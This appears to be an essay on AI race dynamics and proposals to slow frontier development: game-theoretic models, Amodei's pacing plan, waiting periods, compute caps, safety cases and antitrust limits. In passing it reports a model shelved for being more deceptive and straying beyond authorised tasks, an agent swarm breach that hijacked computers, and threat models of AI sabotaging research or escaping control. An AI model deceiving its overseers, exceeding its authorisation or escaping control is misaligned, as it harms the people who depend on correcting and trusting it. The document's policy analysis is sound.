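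Countries competing over AI face a security dilemma, in which each side builds up its strength to feel safer and so makes the other feel less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes this dilemma worse than missiles did, because AI is hard to count and estimates of what it can do are often wrong. A government that can't tell how advanced its rival is will probably assume the worst. But Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint could provoke China into racing.

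#### Fear of a careless replacement

A company that thinks of itself as careful may conclude that if it slowed down, its customers and researchers would go to a less careful one, leaving humanity in the same danger with worse people in charge. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone, because restraint works only if the whole industry joins in. It would, on its own, accept embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Inspectors would delay a company much less than a slowdown would, so one would expect a company under competitive pressure to prefer this kind of restraint. A month later, however, Anthropic adopted its short waiting period without its rivals.

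If a leading AI company slowed down, rivals would take its business, so its fear of slowing down is reasonable. But every leading company can make the same argument, and they can't all be more careful than the others. A careful company that stays at the front also speeds up the race, because the others have to match its models. It makes the world safer only if it uses its lead to do something they wouldn't have done.

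### The political case against a moratorium

American politicians who oppose a slowdown mostly argue that China would not join in. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The same day, he told CNN that "China will overlap us" if Washington began regulating AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

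Two days later, Johnson gave the fullest version of the argument. He said a moratorium would lose America its edge over China and have serious consequences for the security of every American family. He rejected an international agency for AI, but expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as favouring independent auditors and transparency from developers. He thought companies could regulate themselves, saying of a slowdown, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

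That last remark doesn't fit with the rest. If a slowdown would hand the lead to China, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. And if competition traps the companies in a prisoner's dilemma, they won't slow down by choice. Johnson could answer that companies can resume at once if China catches up, whereas Congress takes years to repeal a law. That is a fair objection to a badly designed moratorium, but a weaker one to a moratorium that lapses automatically if a rival breaks the agreement.

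Bessent took a similar view, calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to compete with Chinese ones. But on 16 September he told Axios in a statement that the United States was still the leader in AI and was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Scoop*). Curi and Caputo also reported that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down.

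On 20 September, after talks in New York with China's vice-premier, Bessent said that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump had resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that in October Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but agreed that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. So the administration acknowledges that the two countries share some dangers, but it doesn't accept a slowdown as the remedy.

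Competition is a strong argument against slowing down alone. It is a much weaker argument against a slowdown that China joins, because nobody would concede a lead. Opponents can reply that China might agree and then cheat, but that is a verification problem, which inspectors might be able to solve.

Bessent's point about distillation also weakens the case. If Chinese firms learn much from American models, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and slow them down too, though probably not by as much. The same point counts against his plan for open-source models, which Chinese firms could download instead of distilling.

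### The costs of delay

Even if everyone kept to a slowdown, it would delay any new medicines and cheaper goods that AI is going to produce, and some people would die or stay poor as a result. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that without an agreed slowdown, a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade. On that forecast, each year of complete delay would put off about ten years of progress at the ordinary rate.

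Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A six-month delay would then mean 500,000 preventable deaths. But with about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 16,000 would save as many lives on average. Someone who thinks extinction is even slightly likely, and that six months of safety work would noticeably reduce the risk, should therefore accept the delay. An open-ended moratorium is much harder to justify. If it lasted thirty years, it would mean 30 million preventable deaths on the same assumption, and would have to lower the risk by nearly 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives.

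They also assume that the delay would make AI safer. If researchers learned little in the meantime, or a careless company used the time to take the lead, the lives would be lost without any gain in safety. But slowing the development of frontier models wouldn't stop hospitals and businesses from using existing ones. If the benefits are held back mostly by slow adoption, as Narayanan argues, a pause in development would postpone fewer of them than the example suggests.

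The second disadvantage of restraint is losing ground to competitors. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, plans to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His plan shows that at least one large Chinese company intends to compete, though it doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept in a deal.

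People who make this argument also tend to compare a slowdown with an American victory. Rendall and colleagues object that at most one side can win a race, and it might not be the United States. A race could also lead to war, or end with neither side in control of what it had built. A fair comparison would set a slowdown against all of these outcomes, weighted by their likelihood.

### Common rules in other dangerous industries

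Competitors in other dangerous industries already hold back, because the law makes them all do so. A drug company would make more money if it could skip clinical trials while its rivals ran them. It accepts the trials because its rivals must run them too, so being careful doesn't put it behind. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but none may sell an airliner before a regulator certifies it. Amodei wants binding rules for all frontier developers for much the same reason.

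The numbers from the first table show why this can work. Suppose a government imposes a fine worth 3 on any company that races. Racing against a rival that slows now brings 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from slowing down as well. Racing against a rival that also races brings −2, which is worse than the 0 from being left behind. Slowing down is now the better choice whatever the other company does. The companies needn't trust each other or care about safety, as long as they expect the government to catch and fine anyone who races.

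The comparison with drug and aircraft regulation has limits. Those regulators mostly control what companies sell, but a frontier AI company can do harm with a model it has never released, so the rules would have to cover what happens inside its laboratories. Drug and aircraft regulators also have long experience of what goes wrong, whereas there is still no agreed test to show that a very capable AI model is safe.

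National rules reach some foreign companies. A foreign manufacturer has to satisfy American regulators to sell airliners in the United States, and a Chinese AI developer that wanted American customers could face the same demand. But a government that builds AI for its own army or economy doesn't need American customers, and nobody could fine it for racing.

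## The case that rivals could agree out of self-interest

Even a government that nobody can punish for racing might hold back if it expected the winner to lose control of the AI, because it could then gain more from an agreed halt than from winning. People who make this argument think that selfish, well-informed rivals would choose restraint if each could trust the other to do the same.

### The stag hunt

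Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives a version with two hunters. A hunter who chases a hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 each, but one who hunts it alone gets 0.

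| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A does best to hunt whatever B hunts. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual racing is stable. With these payoffs, A should hunt stag only if A is more than 75% sure that B will. If A thinks B is equally likely to hunt either, A will hunt hare, even though both would do better hunting stag together.

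Skyrms is pessimistic about moving a group from hunting hare to hunting stag. Where everyone hunts hare, anyone who tries for a stag alone goes hungry and soon gives up. The move is harder for large groups. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 66%. In one of his models, though, a single hunter deals with all the others. When that hunter switches to stag, the rest probably follow within two rounds, but they follow a switch back to hare just as quickly.

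In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis applied both games to arms races in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they would gain little by cheating, lose little by being cheated, and expect the other side to cooperate. The case for an AI agreement relies mostly on the first condition, since a state that cheated and won the race might lose control of the AI it built.

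### When restraint becomes the better reply

An illustration with invented payoffs makes the argument more exact. Two equal rivals want a prize worth *V*. If both restrain, they develop AI safely and share the prize, so each gets *V*/2. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them *L*. If there is no disaster, a side that races alone takes the whole prize, and two sides that both race have an even chance of winning it. A's average payoffs are then:

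| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | *V*/2 | −*pL* |
| A races | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* | (1 − *p*)*V*/2 − *pL* |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining too when *V*/2 > (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*, or equivalently when *p* > *V*/(2(*V* + *L*)). This threshold is one quarter if the disaster is as bad as the prize is good, and one twentieth if the disaster is nine times as bad. The rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below the threshold and a stag hunt when it is above.

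But if B races, A does better to race too unless disaster is certain, because A faces the danger either way and racing gives it a chance of the prize. A government could therefore join a race that it believes has a 10% chance of ruining its own country.

A would need some assurance that B will restrain. Under the same payoffs, if the disaster is nine times as bad as the prize is good and the risk is 6%, A should restrain only if it is more than 82% confident that B will too. That threshold falls to 47% at a 10% risk and 21% at a 20% risk.

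*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model but puts the threshold for the nine-to-one case at 10%. That is twice the illustration's figure, because mutual restraint is worth nothing in the post's model but brings each side half the prize in the illustration. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who argued that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can strike back if attacked. In Ash's view, making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser cannot retaliate, and restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

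The post replies that 50% is the right threshold only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. It adds that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. That is correct, but how much A must trust B does depend on it. In the illustration, the loser gets nothing, and at a 10% risk of disaster A needs 47% confidence in B. If losing were as bad as disaster, A would need 90%. Ash picked the wrong threshold, but he was right that fear of losing can keep a race going.

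Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the same two possibilities by a different method in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They compare what a country gains from accelerating alone (its extra chance of finishing first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place) with the harm that acceleration does to both countries. If the gain is larger, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too.

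They then account for the money that countries earn from AI before anyone finishes the race. Restraint is easier to sustain if countries earn more from steady development than from sprinting, and these earnings matter more the further away the finish is. In the case of AI, they probably make an agreement harder, because companies with slightly better models already earn more.

A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the argument depends heavily on shared danger. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and adds complications one at a time. Powerful new weapons, repeated dealings and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each made competition worse. Root found possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

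### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues examine in more detail when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, and a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Somebody eventually builds superintelligence either way, so a pause here means building it safely.

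The outcome depends on four quantities: the gap in capability between the states, the winner's advantage (*W*), the harm from losing control (*C*), and uncertainty about the technology (*σ*). *W* runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything. *C* is measured against a safe win worth 1, and it can be greater than 1. A higher *σ* makes a lead or a sprint less decisive. A state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% when *σ* is 0.1, but only to 68% when *σ* is 0.2.

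Different values produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. Trust is the stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. In Subversion, the leading state pauses but the trailing one races, hoping to overtake it.

For two equal states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these ranges of *C*:

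| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Outcome depends on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

In the first row, a moratorium benefits both states if each thinks that losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and trusts the other to pause. If each thinks it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if its rival raced. Neither would pause alone in the simpler illustration, where any race is equally dangerous. Here only the winner's precautions count, and a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18% chance of winning safely, which matters a lot if a catastrophe is bad enough.

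The other rows suggest two things that could make a moratorium easier. Governments could reduce the winner's advantage, for example by promising to share the benefits. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because racing to build it then looks less likely to succeed.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because experts, the public and governments have become more worried since 2023. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. It shows growing concern, mostly in Western countries, but not what value of *C* any government has in mind. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be careful with their reading of the trend.

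### Why the reasons for racing may defeat themselves

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly, for three reasons.

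The first is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't grasp what was at stake, couldn't see how far the project had got, or thought it had a good chance of winning the race. But if China didn't grasp the stakes, it wouldn't be racing at all. A project that large would be very hard to hide. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close, and the United States wouldn't have the comfortable lead it had hoped to use for safety work. Spying makes the problem worse, because the United States can't keep a lead if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

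Rivals might also agree to slow down because each could lose control of its own AI. An AI able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the country that made it. A country would gain a decisive advantage only if its AI's capabilities grew too suddenly for rivals to catch up, and such sudden growth would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control the AI.

Even a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A democracy that won a race to protect itself from autocracy could therefore become an autocracy itself.

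Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that even far from perfect inspection could be good enough. Their payoff table doesn't quite fit this argument, because it gives 2 to a state that restrains while its rival races and 0 to the rival, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. If those two numbers are swapped to match the text, a state should restrain whenever it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

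Elsewhere they give an example that requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It races because it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build one. Weak inspection might therefore satisfy a government that would much rather come second than risk extinction, but not one that considers coming second just as bad.

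The argument is also less persuasive to people who doubt that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI strengthens a country gradually, a pre-emptive attack is less likely, and governments still have ordinary military and commercial reasons to compete. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That distinction has become harder to draw because the companies selling ordinary AI products are also using their models to build better models.

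### Disagreement, unequal rivals and private companies

The models mostly assume that both sides agree about the danger. In practice, the less worried side can decide the outcome. If the threshold is 5%, a government that puts the risk at 3% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 10% will expect this and race too. Nobody can settle the disagreement by measuring the risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

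Leaders can also disagree about how large the prize is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government convinced enough to fear superintelligence would also realise that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. In the nine-to-one illustration, doubling the prize without changing the disaster raises the threshold from 5% to 9%. So news of a powerful new model could make governments more afraid without making them more willing to stop.

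*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as the state's own capability minus its rival's, weighted by how hostile they are. That measure leaves out the harm from a disaster, so racing is always the better choice under it. But the paper makes a good case that governments might think this way, because defeat by a rival feels immediate while loss of control is a later danger.

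Agreement is also harder when one state has a lead. In the first row of the table for equal states, a moratorium could hold once *C* reached 1.6. If one state is far enough ahead to win an evenly run race 73% of the time, the formulas give a threshold of 2.8, because the trailing state expects to lose if both are careful and so has more to gain from sprinting. If the leader would win 88% of the time, it would pause even alone when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, while its rival raced to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency to sprint among trailing players in a race game.

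The leader may not want a deal either if it expects to win a race and thinks the risk is low. Rendall and colleagues warn that the two sides may not even agree on who is ahead. A leader could promise not to use its advantage to dominate its rival, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this kind of signal. But the real temptation to break that promise would come only after the rival had lost the power to respond.

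Private companies have a further reason to race, because other people would bear most of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a country would lose nine times what victory is worth in a disaster, but a company can lose only what it owns, which is worth about as much as its prize. The country's threshold is then 5% and the company's is 25%. At a 10% risk, two governments would be in a stag hunt, while two companies would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

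Extinction would kill the companies' executives too, so they have some reason to care about the worst outcome, but less reason to care about a smaller disaster that mainly hurts strangers. One reader of the LessWrong post added that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may expect to gain a great deal personally from developing it quickly. Governments can make companies pay for more of the damage, but governments don't always act in their country's long-term interest. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can favour a quick gain over a safer future.

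### What each side believes about the other

Awareness of risk can change a government's own estimate of *p* or *L*. In the nine-to-one illustration, raising the estimated risk from 3% to 10% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the confidence the government needs in its rival by more than half.

A joint scientific assessment can also change what a government thinks its rival believes. Imagine that two governments both put the risk at 10%, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other is worried enough to hold back. Each needs that chance to be 47% before it will hold back itself, so both race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that it isn't worried. If a joint assessment then raised the 40% to 60%, both could hold back, even though each still put the risk at 10%.

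Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to establish common knowledge of the risks, since China may race despite its own worries if it expects the United States to do so. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* argues that states mistrust each other partly because each is unsure how others see its view of the situation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts experiments in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes similarly found that people were more likely to cooperate when they understood the dilemma and had reason to think that others would not defect.

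A government's statements of concern are weak evidence of what it will do, because even a government that intends to race has a reason to sound alarmed if that might slow its rival. Delaying its own project would be more convincing, since it would lose ground if the rival kept going. Inspection could help even where neither side believes what the other says about the danger, because each could see whether the other had stopped a large training run without needing to know why.

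## The case for slowing without stopping, and what companies have done

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together. They would first let outsiders inspect them, so that others could believe a promise to slow down.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal for a pause because researchers could have learned little from that year's models. He wrote that studying them for clues about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But with the models of 2026, he thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

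This is a good argument about technical research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules and set up regulators. Governments could have started on both with the models available at the time, and Amodei's own plan now depends on such institutions.

Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face breach changed his mind. He thought self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The breach made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, with greater abilities and the same faults, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

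His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
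3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of three rival companies responded favourably the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks and would admit evaluators on the same terms, as quoted in *Pacing the Frontier*, a blog post by the software developer Manton Reece. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk was not purely a rival. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Hassabis also agreed in public. Neither Altman's reply nor Musk's specified how much slower his company would go.

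### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
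3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until 60 to 90 days had passed, and a qualified agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
5. The government paces the frontier. Amodei's preferred method is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

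Several of these rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

Amodei also opposed using the federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas, and wanted companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points. He objected to the premise that good choices by developers can make the risks "very small", which he thought Amodei had asserted without argument.

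### Three ways to pace

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares pacing to flattening the curve in an epidemic. Governments would let AI development go faster when they felt secure and slow it when they thought institutions might be overwhelmed. Leicht prefers this to a pause, after which development might resume in worse conditions. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters promise too much and opponents attack proposals that nobody has made. There are at least three serious candidates for what it could mean, and they limit quite different things.

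#### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how soon a company can use a new model to help build the next one. The company could still sell the new model in the meantime, but its researchers would have to use an older one.

Suppose AI speeds up a company's research by a factor that doubles every 90 days. A company that waits 90 days gets half the speed-up it could have had. One that waits 14 days gets about 90% of it, and one that waits nine months gets an eighth. The real effect would build up over time, because slower research also delays the next model.

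In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested a nine-month delay in *How to pace the US frontier*. They saw a second advantage in postponing the point at which an AI model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

The main weakness in Amodei's version is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small upgrades, each too minor to meet that threshold. It could also disagree with its inspectors about what counts as AI research. Amodei notes that companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make calculations on chips more efficient. A ban on all such work would be hard to apply, but if the law exempted too much of it, a company could carry on nearly as before.

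#### Caps on compute for AI research

A compute cap limits how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Under a cap, capabilities research might get 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. The company would therefore have more compute to earn money with, at least until its models fell behind those of an uncapped rival.

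To enforce the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, measure it in chip-hours, and classify it by whether it improved capabilities. Independent auditors would check the published totals. The simplest way to cheat would be to leave some chips out of the log. Classification is harder to check, because much safety research also makes models more useful, and a company can train its next model on the answers its current model gives customers. Larsen and Dean count both as capabilities work, but admit that many cases are borderline.

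Lifland and colleagues propose a way around some of these problems. Companies would reserve, for example, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to decide what counted as safety research, because a company that used that share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

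A cap can also be set at the wrong level. If it is a share of a company's total compute, the company can do more research each year just by buying more chips. A fixed amount avoids that, but researchers may learn to do more with the same compute, so somebody would have to keep measuring how fast models were improving and adjust the cap.

#### Holding models back until a safety case is made

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Under this method, a company has to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. If they find the argument weak, the company stops development until it has dealt with their objections. This method comes closest to Amodei's fifth principle.

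A cap on risk would limit danger directly, whereas time and compute are only stand-ins for it. A company could go ahead only if its model was safe. Lifland and colleagues thought that a well-run version would be the best system, and gave as an example a rule that a company must impose less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. That limit is looser than it sounds, because a 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% over a year.

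But nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that researchers don't know, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to say yes, and companies might carry on as dangerously as before, now with official approval. A regulator could also favour one company over another, or hold a safe model back for too long.

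Westover also objects that, even if auditors never made a mistake, stopping only when a model is dangerous is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. By then, thieves may already have stolen the methods for building the model, and governments may have too little time to negotiate.

Westover proposes limiting AI research immediately with a waiting period or a compute cap, and developing a science of risk assessment in the meantime. That order seems right because auditors can already check dates and chip-hours, though these are crude measures of danger, but can't yet check whether a powerful model is safe.

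### What the companies have done

Anthropic went furthest in November. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

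The company also adopted its 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and the period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Moving these people may matter more than the delay, because they can no longer work on making models more capable.

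Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would invite a whistleblower to expose it. Audited compute figures of the kind Larsen and Dean propose would help outsiders judge this.

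Investors didn't seem worried. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish every delay.

OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

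OpenAI did roughly what a safety-case rule would have required, without such a rule in place. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited weeks rather than months. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company's researchers from using it.

By the time companies made these gestures, some had weakened their written promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a looser policy, under which it would consider a delay mainly if it led the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

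Companies have a reason to make their promises depend on what rivals do. Amodei's company had said before the September essay that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Any agreed slowdown would also rest on conditional promises. But the companies' conditions mostly let them relax their standards when a rival is careless, without obliging them to slow down when a rival is careful. A single reckless release could therefore loosen standards at several companies.

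The record suggests that companies will accept delays of several weeks when they choose the timing themselves. No leading company has yet kept a written promise when doing so meant falling behind its competitors.

### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long the various measures would delay dangerous capabilities. The figures for the compute cap come from Larsen and Dean, and the rest come from Lifland.

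| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
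| Compute cap of 15% | A rapid, self-feeding rise in AI capabilities | About a year |

The estimate for Anthropic's training delay assumes that the company's other research continues. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the model they eventually train starts from a better position, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

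The figures for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. The figure for the longer wait holds only if the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. The figure for the 14-day wait holds only if the wait lasts throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as a trial. Larsen and Dean also assume that their cap starts in January 2027, and they call their figure a rough estimate.

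Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own model of how much AI accelerates research. If human judgement or slow experiments limit progress, as Narayanan expects, taking the newest model away from researchers would matter less than the table suggests.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2 to 3 days, because he was measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back and the project was measuring how much extra time the world gains. The 14-day wait looks better, since it produces several times as much delay and the company can keep selling its newest model throughout.

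### What competition law allows

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump White House on AI, says executives who ask for help in slowing down are already free to do so. House Speaker Johnson told them much the same. This is legally correct, since American competition law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, and Anthropic has just done so.

Slowing down becomes legally harder when competitors agree to do it together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps. An agreement on safety tests might well pass, but an agreement to release better models more slowly looks much more like a limit on output.

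A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason to doubt that judges or agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all.

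The first lawsuit came less than a week later, on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They seek to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that the executives' replies to Amodei's essay formed an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. Huamani reported that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules.

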